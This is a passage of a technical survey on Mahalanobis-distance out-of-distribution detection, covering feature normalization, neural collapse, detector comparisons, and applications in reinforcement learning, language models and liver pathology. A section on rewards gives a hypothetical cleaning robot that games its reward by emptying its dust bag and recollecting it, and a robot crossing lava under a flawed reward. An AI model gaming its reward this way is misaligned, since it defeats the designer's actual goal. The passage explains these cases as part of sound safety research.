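The first test concerns the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. If a class is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared length of its vectors has mean Tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖² and variance 2Tr(Σ²) + 4μᵀΣμ. With many features, the length hardly varies. Suppose a class has 1,024 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, and its mean lies 32 units from the origin. The squared length then averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so about 95% of the vectors are between 43.5 and 47 units long.

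Müller and Hein drew vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's 1,024-dimensional features. The lengths of these vectors varied little within each class, as the formula predicts, but those of the real feature vectors varied widely both within and between classes.

In the second test, they subtracted the class means, standardized the features along a chosen direction, and plotted the resulting quantiles against those of a Gaussian. Gaussian data would give a straight line. For SwinV2-B and another network, DeiT3, the plots bent away from the line at the ends in all three directions shown, so extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian.

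The third test compares each class's variance with the pooled variance. After whitening with the tied covariance matrix, every class should have a variance of 1 in every direction. The average squared deviation from 1 was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3, so a typical class variance was off by about 50%. Sampling error is too small to explain this, since with about 1,300 images per class it would contribute only about 0.0015 for Gaussian features.

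The transformer with the good detection results nearly passed all three tests. Its vector lengths varied little, its quantile plots were almost straight, and its average squared deviation was 0.05.

Heavy tails alone need not spoil the ranking, as the multivariate t distribution showed. Differences between classes, in scale as well as in shape, are more harmful. Suppose class A has vectors about 10 units long with a sideways standard deviation of 1, and class B has vectors about 30 units long with a sideways standard deviation of 3. The pooled sideways variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A sideways deviation of 3 units is three standard deviations for class A and one for class B, yet the tied matrix gives both a D² of 9/5 = 1.8.

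### Why short vectors pass as normal

On SwinV2-B, longer feature vectors tended to get a larger D², whether or not the image was normal. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the feature vectors of the OOD images by a constant. The detector caught every OOD image when the vectors were doubled in length and accepted all of them when the vectors were halved or shrunk to zero.

A vector of zeros can score as normal because it lacks the random variation of real features. With 1,024 features, small deviations along many directions give normal points an average D² of about 1,024 from their own class mean. For the zero vector, D² is μᵀS⁻¹μ, where μ is the nearest class mean. If that mean lies 20 standard deviations from the origin, D² is 400, far below that of a typical normal image. The region near the origin is therefore another case of the empty centre described earlier. A two-sided test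 might not help here, because normal images with short vectors also get low scores.

This explains a failure that other researchers had already noticed. Black or single-colour images often activate a network only weakly, so their feature vectors are short. Müller and Hein used a collection of 17 simple tests made up of synthetic images like these, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of its images. The Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17 tests with SwinV2 and 14 with a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images.

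Short vectors are a less convincing explanation for the errors on natural photographs, because Müller and Hein found that NINCO images often had longer vectors than normal images across several networks. The poor fit of the tied covariance matrix probably contributes more to these errors.

### Dividing by the length

The remedy is to divide every feature vector z by its norm ‖z‖, both when estimating the class means and tied covariance matrix and when scoring new inputs. This requires no retraining and adds no hyperparameters.

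Both classes in the example now have a sideways standard deviation of about 0.1. The same deviation of 3 units gives a D² of about 8 for class A and 1 for class B, close to the correct values of 9 and 1.

Real features also fit the model better after normalization. The average squared deviation of the class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3, and the quantile plots moved closer to a straight line. False alarms became more evenly distributed across classes. At the threshold that rejects 5% of normal test images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before normalization and 728 afterwards. If every image had the same chance of rejection, they would come from roughly 900.

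SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the number of failed synthetic tests fell from 10 to zero. Müller and Hein then compared the plain and normalized distances on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent, averaged over five OOD data sets:

| Network | Plain | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 27.8 | 18.8 |
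| EVA02-L | 19.7 | 17.7 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ViT-B, "augreg2" | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B, "augreg" | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L, "augreg" | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| Average of all 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Normalization helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. ViT-B "augreg" is the transformer that came close to passing the three tests, so normalization had little to correct. A change in fine-tuning can determine whether the plain distance works. ViT-B "augreg2" started from the same pretrained network as ViT-B "augreg", but its developers fine-tuned it with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It classifies slightly more accurately, but its FPR95 with the plain distance is more than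 twice as high.

The third exception, a ResNet-50 with standard training, needs a different explanation. Normalization lowered its FPR95 on near OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far ones from 32.2% to 43.0%. For this network, the length of the feature vector apparently helps identify far OOD images, and normalization discards that information. A ResNet-101 showed the same pattern, although its overall average improved slightly.

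Normalization also helps the relative distance, but less, lowering its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%. On near OOD images, the two normalized distances are almost equal, at 52.9% for the ordinary distance and 53.3% for the relative one. Their overall averages differ because of far OOD images, where the FPR95 calculated from the averages is about 23% for the ordinary distance and 29% for the relative one.

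Normalization discards length, so the detector misses an input whose feature vector has an extreme length but an ordinary direction. Normalization also makes the distance depend on the units of the features, as shrinkage towards the identity does, and, unlike shrinkage, on the choice of origin. This dependence matters little for a fixed network, because the scale and origin of its activations are fixed.

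### Keeping part of the length

Janiak and colleagues make normalization adjustable. They replace z with

z/‖z‖^β,

which keeps the direction and changes the length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1 − β). With β = 0 the vector stays the same, and with β = 1 every vector has length 1. Values in between reduce the differences in length without removing them. For example, β = 0.5 turns lengths of 10 and 40 into 3.2 and 6.3. Negative values exaggerate the differences, and values above 1 make the longest vectors the shortest.

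The best β varied widely across networks and OOD data sets, and finding it directly requires OOD images. Janiak and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only normal data. They found that the product of two numbers predicts how well Mahalanobis detectors work across networks, and that lower values go with better detection.

The first number is the local intrinsic dimension m, the number of dimensions that the data appear to fill around a typical point. In m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as rᵐ. For each point, the estimate uses the distances r₁ to r₅₀ to its 50 nearest neighbours:

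m = −1 / (average of log(rⱼ/r₅₀)).

The result is then averaged over the data set. The second number is the spectral slope s. To compute it, Janiak and colleagues sort the eigenvalues of the tied covariance matrix from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means that the variance falls quickly from one eigen-direction to the next.

To choose β, they compute m|s| on held-out ImageNet training images for values of β between −2 and 2. They average the values of m|s| at the two ends of this range and select the β in between whose m|s| differs most from that average. The selected β is usually at a peak of m|s| and sometimes at a trough.

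The rule therefore often selects the β with the highest product, even though a low product predicts good detection across networks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a relationship across networks need not determine the best β within a single network. They link the product to how much log D² varies among normal inputs, but this variation rises with β in some networks and falls in others. Support for the rule therefore comes mainly from its empirical results.

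Those results are positive but modest. Over 12 networks and five OOD data sets, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for the plain distance, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β. The rule was most useful where full normalization did harm. On two vision transformers, β = 1 raised the FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen β gave 35.8% and 25.3%. On one version of EVA02, however, the chosen β gave 39.5%, which was worse than the 38.2% with β = 1.

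### Neural collapse

Normalization removes differences in length, but training can also leave too little variation within each class. Papyan and colleagues observed in 2020 that when training continues after a network has learned to classify its training images, the features approach a simple arrangement known as neural collapse. Kim and Yoon list its four properties:

- The features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
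- The class means move equally far from their common centre and from each other.
- The weights of the output layer line up with the class means.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The first property is a problem for the Mahalanobis distance. The tied covariance matrix measures variation within classes, so as this variation disappears, the matrix approaches zero and becomes nearly singular. Unlike a shortage of samples, this problem does not go away with more training images, because training also makes the features of the added images nearly identical within each class.

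If training divided the variance by the same factor in every direction, every D² would increase by that factor, and the ranking would stay the same until the variance reached zero. But the variance may shrink much more in some directions than in others. Diagonal loading then changes the ranking, because the constant it adds is much larger than the smallest variances.

New images may also collapse less than the training images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* cites earlier research showing that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set. Suppose the variance along one direction is 0.0001 for training images and 0.01 for new normal ones. That direction then adds 100 to the D² of a new normal image on average, instead of 1. Estimating the covariance matrix from held-out normal images would avoid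 this mismatch, but requires enough of them.

### Using the distances to all classes

Collapse also produces a pattern that a detector can use. Kim and Yoon's *MahaVar*, described earlier, rewards inputs whose distances to the different classes vary a lot. Suppose that C class means all lie at distance K from one another and a normal input lies exactly at its own class mean. Its squared distances are then 0 to one class and K² to the other C − 1, with a variance of

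(C − 1)K⁴/C².

With 10 classes and K² = 100, this is 900. An input equally far from every class mean has a variance of zero.

When the arrangement is less perfect, Kim and Yoon prove that normal inputs still have the higher variance if the OOD input's feature vector is close enough to perpendicular to every class mean. Their proof uses ordinary distance on centred vectors of length 1, which makes the variance proportional to the squared length of the vector's projection onto the space spanned by the class means. This projection was longer on average for normal inputs than for OOD inputs in all 22 combinations of network and data set with at least as many features as classes.

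The theory also predicts that the variance term should help less when the features have too few dimensions to place the class means at equal distances from one another, which takes at least 999 dimensions for 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, the term raised the AUROC by 1.2 percentage points for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and for a Swin-B with 1,024, but by only 0.3 for a ViT-B with 768. Three networks are too few to confirm the explanation, since they differ in more than their number of features.

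The full *MahaVar* score combines the variance term with normalized features. The table gives its average AUROC in per cent on three benchmarks, along with the best result from the other kinds of detector in Kim and Yoon's main comparison:

| Normal data | Plain | Normalized | *MahaVar* | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.8 (nearest neighbours) |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 81.7 (ASH) |
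| ImageNet, three networks | 80.2 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 86.4 (NNGuide) |

The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to nearby training images. ASH removes weak activations and rescales the rest. NNGuide combines the class scores with similarity to nearby training images. Most of the improvement over the plain distance comes from normalization, and the variance term adds at most about one percentage point.

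### Does tighter clustering hurt detection?

If collapse damages the covariance matrix, making each class more compact should worsen detection. Ray (2026) tested this in *Don't Collapse Your Features* by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls each image's features towards the mean of its class. CenterLoss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distances from 2.5 to 7.5. Average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%, while classification accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%.

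The difference in AUROC may be due to chance, because Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five training runs with CenterLoss averaged 93.4% AUROC, with a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points and a best result of 94.5%. The difference of 1.2 points is about what one would expect between two runs of the same method.

The experiment also does not isolate the Mahalanobis distance, because Ray's final score comes from a small neural network that combines the distance with the similarity to the class means and the uncertainty of the softmax output. Ray trained this network on examples that included house numbers and random noise, two of the three kinds of OOD image in the test. Ray proposes a poorly conditioned covariance matrix as one explanation for the result, but did not measure how CenterLoss affected the matrix.

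By contrast, a 2025 study by Harun and colleagues, cited in *A Systematic Analysis*, controlled the degree of collapse during training and reported that stronger collapse helped OOD detection. It is therefore still unclear whether collapse helps or hurts the Mahalanobis distance in particular.

### Where other detectors do better

*A Systematic Analysis*, first posted in November 2025, examines how the best detector depends on training. The researchers compared 22 scores on two main types of network: VGG-13, trained from scratch in three ways, and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The normal data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They sorted the OOD data sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the normal data in the features of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. They used statistical tests to find which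 scores were indistinguishable from the best in each setting.

On VGG-13, scores based on the network's class outputs worked best for near OOD inputs. Scores that measure the angle to the class directions or the distance to the boundaries between classes worked best for far OOD inputs. On the vision transformer, many of the best scores measured the error when the features are reconstructed from their leading principal components. The normalized Mahalanobis distance beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely reached the top group.

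The researchers also measured eight aspects of neural collapse in each network. VGG-13 was much closer to full collapse than the transformer, and networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors. Using only these measurements from VGG-13, they built a model that recommends a shortlist of about eight detectors for a new network. On a ResNet-18, the best detector on the shortlist had an average shortfall from the best of all 22 that was 55% to 80% smaller than that of any single fixed choice. The shortlist also beat random ones of the same size on ResNet-18, but on 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist did almost as well.

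The normalized distance did much better on ImageNet. It was the best of 21 scores in 34% of the combinations of network and OOD data set, compared with 6% for the plain distance. It was also the best single choice for three of the five groups of networks: ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT-B/16. For 16 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, the best single choice was fDBD, which uses the distance to the boundaries between classes.

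Müller and Hein's results are more favourable to the normalized distance. It had the lowest average FPR95 on 30 of their 44 networks and beat ViM, the strongest detector of another kind, by 7 percentage points on average. ViM, which combines the class scores with the part of the feature vector outside the leading principal components, did slightly better on some EVA and DeiT networks.

The ranking of detectors can change with the type of network. In Kim and Yoon's tests on ResNet-50, ASH and a related method, SCALE, beat *MahaVar*. On Swin-B, SCALE's AUROC was only 63.6%, and ASH's was 23.2%, far worse than guessing. The ranking can also depend on the measure. On CIFAR-10, *MahaVar* had a slightly higher AUROC than the energy score, which is computed from the class outputs, but a worse FPR95 (45.6% compared with 39.8%).

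## Detectors in use: reinforcement learning, language models and tissue images

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earn a high reward. A novelty detector can warn that the agent has reached a state unlike those in its training. Unlike image benchmarks, reinforcement learning does not provide independent samples, a fixed network or a class label for every training input.

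### Reference data that depend on the agent

Consecutive states of a game are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them contain far less information than 10,000 separate photographs. Suppose the reference data are a single recording of 10,000 states with 50 Gaussian features, and each feature's correlation with its earlier values is 0.99 after one step and shrinks by a factor of 0.99 with each further step. Normal states from a new recording then have an average D² of about 82 instead of 50, roughly what 130 independent samples would give. A chi-squared cutoff of 67.5, meant to flag 5% of normal states, would flag most of them. Many short recordings therefore make better reference data than a single long one.

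The reference data also depend on the policy. Each action changes the states that follow, so the agent helps to generate its own future inputs (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026, *OOD-RL-Bench*). If further training teaches the agent a new route through a game, the states it visits become novel even though the game has not changed.

### Grouping states by action

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the missing class labels with the agent's actions. Their policy network ends in a softmax over the possible actions, and the layer before it has 512 features. The detector works as follows:

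1. Record states and the action the agent takes in each.
2. Reduce the features to 50 principal components.
3. Estimate a separate mean and covariance matrix for each action.
4. For a new state, compute D² to every action's mean and keep the smallest.
5. Flag the state if this exceeds the chi-squared cutoff for 50 features, which is 67.5 at the 5% level.

A robust version uses the MCD for each action. Neither version uses shrinkage.

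The case for Gaussian features is weaker here than it was for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues borrow the softmax argument of Lee and colleagues, but that argument needs a tied covariance matrix. With a separate matrix for each action, the quadratic terms don't cancel, so Gaussian classes don't lead to a softmax. The groups also may not form natural clusters, because several actions are often equally good in the same state. The cutoff is also inexact. Zhang and colleagues treat the smallest D² as chi-squared, but the smallest distance is always less than or equal to the distance to the state's own group.

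They tested the detector on six Atari games with three kinds of outlier: random noise, images from other games, and adversarial changes that push the policy towards its least preferred action. Half of the test states were outliers, so a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 50%, and one that catches every outlier with 5% false alarms has 97.5%. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for the ordinary and robust versions, with different shares of outliers in the reference data:

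| Game | Outliers | Ordinary, 0% | Robust, 0% | Ordinary, 1% | Robust, 1% | Ordinary, 10% | Robust, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing Derby | Weak adversarial changes | 99.2 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 66.3 | 99.1 |
| Tutankham | Fishing Derby images | 66.7 | 95.3 | 55.4 | 95.4 | 50.5 | 95.6 |
| Tutankham | Enduro images | 99.1 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 95.4 | 49.1 | 91.1 |
| Space Invaders | Random noise | 73.6 | 96.8 | 61.5 | 95.8 | 49.9 | 53.1 |
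| Breakout | Space Invaders images | 50.5 | 91.8 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 48.9 | 43.2 |
| Asterix | Space Invaders images | 49.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 43.6 |

In the first three rows, outliers in the reference data make the ordinary version fail and barely affect the robust one, as expected from masking. But the robust version also fails in some rows with 10% outliers, which the MCD should easily tolerate. The failures may come from two earlier steps: computing the principal components with a non-robust method from the contaminated data, and grouping by action, which can concentrate the outliers. If the policy chooses the same action for most foreign images, they may form the majority of that action's group.

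Masking cannot explain the robust version's large advantage with clean reference data, because that data contains no outliers. Part of the advantage may come from the threshold. In the game Enduro, the robust version was 95.9% accurate on several very different kinds of outlier, so it probably caught nearly all of them and raised false alarms on about 8% of normal states. The ordinary version reached 99.4% on adversarial changes, so its false-alarm rate was at most 1.2%. Because the two versions had different false-alarm rates at the same cutoff, comparing their AUROCs would have been fairer.

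The form of the covariance matrix mattered less. On stronger adversarial changes in Breakout, accuracy was 94.8% with variances only, 95.2% with one matrix shared by all actions and 95.3% with a separate matrix for each action. Keeping more than 50 principal components generally helped, which agrees with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that low-variance directions can reveal novelty.

### Detecting outliers while the policy changes

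Zhang and colleagues also ran the detector during training, when the features change along with the policy. They estimated each action's mean and covariance matrix from a moving window of 10,240 states, half of which they replaced at each update. The first half of training had no outliers. In the second half, four of the eight parallel copies of the game produced corrupted states, and the method removed any stretch of play in which the detector flagged at least half the states.

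This rule makes the detector less sensitive to a badly set cutoff. The ordinary version used all 512 features here. With 10,240 independent Gaussian states, its 5% cutoff would flag about 22% of new normal states, but the flagged states would rarely make up half of a stretch.

During training, the ordinary distance sometimes beat the robust one, and neither was always better than using the variances alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the covariance estimates were noisy and because reducing the features to 50 for the robust version lost information. They found that accurate detection may improve the agent's reward only slightly. Removing flagged states is also risky, since a state may be novel only because the agent has just learned to reach it.

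The later journal version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds conformal thresholds and tests on classical control tasks and autonomous driving. Conformal thresholds require exchangeable scores. Consecutive states are not exchangeable, but whole episodes can be if the policy and environment are fixed. A user could therefore take the highest D² in each normal episode as a single calibration score. The threshold would then control the share of normal episodes with any alarm. This is more useful than controlling the rate per state, because a 5% false-alarm rate per state would mean about 50 false alarms in a normal episode of 1,000 steps.

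### Ordinary states in the wrong order

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant and colleagues (2025) distinguish between states that the agent rarely met in training and environments that respond differently to its actions. In the second case, a state can be familiar even if the way the agent reached it is not. They handle both cases by using a neural network to learn how one state leads to the next, and then applying a conformal detector.

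The Mahalanobis detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* computes D² on selected features, which may be the state alone or a full transition (the state, action and next state). It uses a single mean and adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix when the matrix is poorly conditioned. If an object's next position is its current position plus its velocity, then the position, velocity and next position together have almost no variance along one direction, so a change in the law of motion produces a large D². But if the effect of a thruster depends on the angle of the craft, the rule involves a product of features, and the covariance matrix can't represent it.

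Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. For faults in the agent's actions or the environment's dynamics, they reran the simulation with the fault present, because the agent's reactions change the states it visits. For other anomalies they edited stored recordings, which is simpler but leaves out how a corrupted observation would change the agent's actions in real use.

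Scores can drift during a normal landing, so Mittag and colleagues compared scores from after the onset of each fault with scores from normal runs at the same time step. Several detectors identified corrupted observations and sudden switches in conditions very accurately. Delayed observations and changes in how the environment responds to actions were still hard to detect. A delayed observation is an ordinary state that arrives late, so a distance computed from states alone gives little sign of the delay.

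### What a distance alarm says about the reward

The reward that an agent maximizes is usually a designer's attempt to write down a goal, and the designer can check it only in the situations they thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) illustrates this problem with a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward that works well in a training world of dirt, grass and targets. The robot then enters a world that also contains lava, which the reward does not account for.

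Suppose the reward function gives each square of dirt a weight of −1 and each square of lava a weight of zero, because the designer never considered lava. A direct route over three squares of lava and two of dirt has a total reward of −2, and a detour over nine squares of dirt has a total of −9, so the robot crosses the lava.

A distance alarm could warn the robot when it sees the lava. If lava is one of the recorded features, it was zero throughout training, so its variance is zero. With the pseudo-inverse, a lava square would add nothing to D², but with 0.01 added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, it adds 100. If the robot has only raw observations, the alarm depends on whether lava looks different from the familiar terrains in those observations.

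The alarm means that the state has a combination of features that is absent from the reference data. If those data cover the situations in which the designer checked the reward, nobody has checked it for this state. The reward could still be correct. Unfamiliar but harmless terrain, such as sand, might produce the same D² as lava.

A low D² doesn't show that the reward is right either, because the distance isn't calculated from the reward. Suppose a flawed reward gives a cleaning robot credit for every gram of dust it collects, and the robot learns to empty its bag on the floor and collect the dust again. If the reference data come from this robot's training, they contain many such states, and all of them get a low D².

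Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It considers many possible true rewards and assigns higher probability to those under which the written reward would have led to good behaviour in the training world. The training world had no lava, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava's weight in the true reward, and the robot plans cautiously.

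In the example, suppose the weight of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10 per square. The direct route still has an average reward of −2, so a robot that maximizes the average reward crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because its reward is always −9, while the direct route's could be as low as −32. In the Lavaland experiments, combining uncertainty about the reward with cautious planning led the robot to avoid lava, even when it had no lava feature and relied on raw observations.

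The two approaches can be closely related. Suppose a designer scores some states, and a Bayesian linear regression infers the weight of each feature from the scores. The variance of the inferred reward for a state with features x is

σ² xᵀ(XᵀX + κI)⁻¹x,

where X is the table of scored states, σ² is the variance of the scoring errors and κ is the strength of the prior. Apart from its scale, this is a squared Mahalanobis distance with diagonal loading, measured from zero instead of the mean. In this simple case, uncertainty about the reward is greatest along directions in which the scored states hardly varied, just as D² is most sensitive there.

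A robot can use uncertainty over rewards to compare plans. An alarm only indicates that the state is unusual, so the designer needs a separate rule for what to do next, such as stopping or asking a person. With uncertainty over rewards, the robot can also ignore irrelevant novelty, such as a new wall colour, if colour is known not to affect the reward. But this approach requires a model of how the designer chose the reward, while D² needs only recorded states. Neither approach can distinguish lava from harmless sand, and cautious planning avoids both. Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward worked well in training, so it would not correct the cleaning robot.

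*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies a similar idea without a written reward. The robot infers the value of each terrain from human demonstrations. It is more uncertain about terrains that the demonstrations rarely visit, and it avoids those with high uncertainty.

### Distances on language model features

A model that writes summaries or translations has no classes either. Ren and others adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance to such models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022). For summarization, they fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 examples from xsum, a set of news articles, and a background Gaussian to 10,000 examples from C4, a large collection of web pages. The score is D² under the xsum Gaussian minus D² under the background Gaussian.

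In the image version, the background came from the same training data as the classes, and deviations in directions that the classes share cancelled exactly. In the text version, the background is a different, broader body of text. If a feature has a variance of 1 in news articles and 4 in the background web pages, with the same mean, a deviation of u adds u² − u²/4 = 0.75u² to the score. Such deviations can therefore still change the relative distance for text.

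Ten thousand examples are enough to estimate the covariance matrix for a model of moderate size, such as the translation model trained on English and French, which has 512 features. If the examples are independent, the D² of new normal inputs is only about 5% too large, so the matrix needs little regularization.

The study used AUROC to compare its detector with several baselines, including the plain Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Other baselines estimate the quality of the output, using an inference score for summaries and COMET and Prism for translations. These quality scores don't measure how familiar the input is, because a model can translate an unfamiliar text well or a familiar one badly.

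Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, use Mahalanobis distances to judge whether a model's answer is true. They note that the training data of large models are usually secret and far too big to serve as reference data. They therefore select reference tokens (words or parts of words) with a test of correctness. At each layer of the model, they compute every generated token's distance from the reference tokens and average these distances over the answer. A relative version also computes each token's distance from a background distribution, fitted to tokens that the model generated for other prompts, and subtracts it from the first distance.

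Earlier methods often averaged the token features first and then computed a single distance. With D², the two differ by exactly the spread within the answer:

average D² of the tokens = D² of the average token + average of (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(xᵢ − x̄).

Two tokens at +3 and −3 standard deviations on one feature average to zero, so the older method gives a D² of 0, while averaging the two tokens' squared distances gives 9.

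Averaging can still hide a single wrong word. With 4,096 features, the D² of a normal token has a standard deviation of about 91, so a token that is 300 too high stands out on its own. In an answer of 50 independent tokens, it raises the average by only 6, or about half a standard deviation of that average. Each layer's covariance matrix also has 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and tokens from the same answer are correlated, so the reference data should include many different answers.

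This kind of distance measures how closely an answer resembles correct answers, so it may be low for a false statement in a familiar style and high for a true statement on an unusual subject.

### Finding unfamiliar damage in liver tissue

Before companies test a drug on people, pathologists examine tissue from treated animals for signs of damage. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a system that labels every pixel of a mouse liver slide as healthy tissue, one of eight known kinds of lesion, an area without tissue, or unknown. They used 742 slides from 44 studies and tested the system on studies that were not used for training.

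Graf and colleagues used features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, which they fine-tuned on their slides. It produces 768 features for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. The training data have about 1.7 billion labelled pixels, or at most about 9 million separate patches. With so many patches, the tied covariance matrix needs no shrinkage, and their score formula uses none. But neighbouring patches are correlated, and the number of studies limits how much staining and tissue can vary in the data.

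The system first predicts a class for each pixel. It then normalizes the features to length 1 and measures their distance to the mean of the predicted class, even if another class's mean is closer. If the distance is over the threshold, the system labels the pixel as unknown.

A single threshold for all classes works badly because healthy tissue makes up about 74% of the training pixels. Ballooning, mitosis and microsteatosis (small fat droplets) each account for less than 1%. A threshold that accepts 99% of all pixels could therefore reject every pixel of any one of these classes. Graf and colleagues instead set a threshold for each class from the distances of the training and validation pixels that the system assigned to it. They chose the share to accept, 99.6%, by minimizing false alarms on the validation set, which contained no unknown tissue, while keeping missed lesions at or below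 0.25%.

The test on unknown tissue used two classes left out of training: apoptosis, which is the death of single cells, and artefacts such as folds, blurring and stains. The table gives error rates in per cent, and its first column is an average over classes. The energy score is computed from the network's class outputs.

| Score and thresholds | Abnormal called healthy | Healthy called abnormal | Known lesion called unknown | Unknown called known | Unknown called healthy |
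|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, per class | 0.16 | 0.35 | 3.6 | 10.5 | 0.11 |
| Mahalanobis, single | 0.20 | 0.32 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Energy, per class | 2.38 | 0.28 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| Softmax confidence, per class | 3.32 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 37.5 | 30.1 |
| One-class support vector machine, per class | 2.68 | 0.57 | 14.5 | 32.0 | 24.3 |

Separate thresholds hardly changed how much damage the system missed, but they greatly reduced the share of known lesions labelled unknown. The system also mistook more of the unknown tissue for a known lesion. Graf and colleagues accept this because known lesions are more common and a pathologist would still examine the tissue.

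The other scores missed far more unknown tissue, partly because of their thresholds. When Graf and colleagues chose the best threshold for each score on the test set, the energy score's rate of missed damage fell from 2.38% to 0.66%, while the Mahalanobis distance's rate stayed at 0.16%. Users could not choose thresholds this way in practice, so the distance has a real advantage in working well with thresholds set on known tissue alone.

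The unknown test data included only 78 marked regions, with about 1.06 million pixels. About 85% of these pixels were artefacts, which are easier to recognize than apoptosis. The average D² was about 1,000 for known classes, 4,387 for apoptosis and 7,246 for artefacts. If all the misclassified unknown pixels were apoptosis, the system would have called about 70% of the apoptosis a known lesion and less than 1% of it healthy. The evidence that the system can flag apoptosis as abnormal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can recognize apoptosis as new.

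Normalizing the features made little difference here. Without it, the detector missed 0.14% of the damage instead of 0.16%, and its false alarm rate was 0.38% instead of 0.35%. Separate thresholds may already correct much of the difference in scale between classes. Averaging predictions over 36 shifted positions of the image tiles had a larger effect. A single pass took about 3 minutes per slide instead of 83, but it missed 0.38% of the damage and mistook 21% of the unknown tissue for a known class.

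Graf and colleagues then applied the system to an earlier drug study in which a pathologist had found more vacuolation (small cavities in the cells) at higher doses. The system found the same trend. It also labelled some healthy tissue in the low-dose group as unknown, because the cells contained less glycogen (a stored form of sugar) than most of the training tissue. Graf and colleagues do not count this as an error, since the tissue was unlike the reference data. However, a pathologist had to decide that it was harmless.
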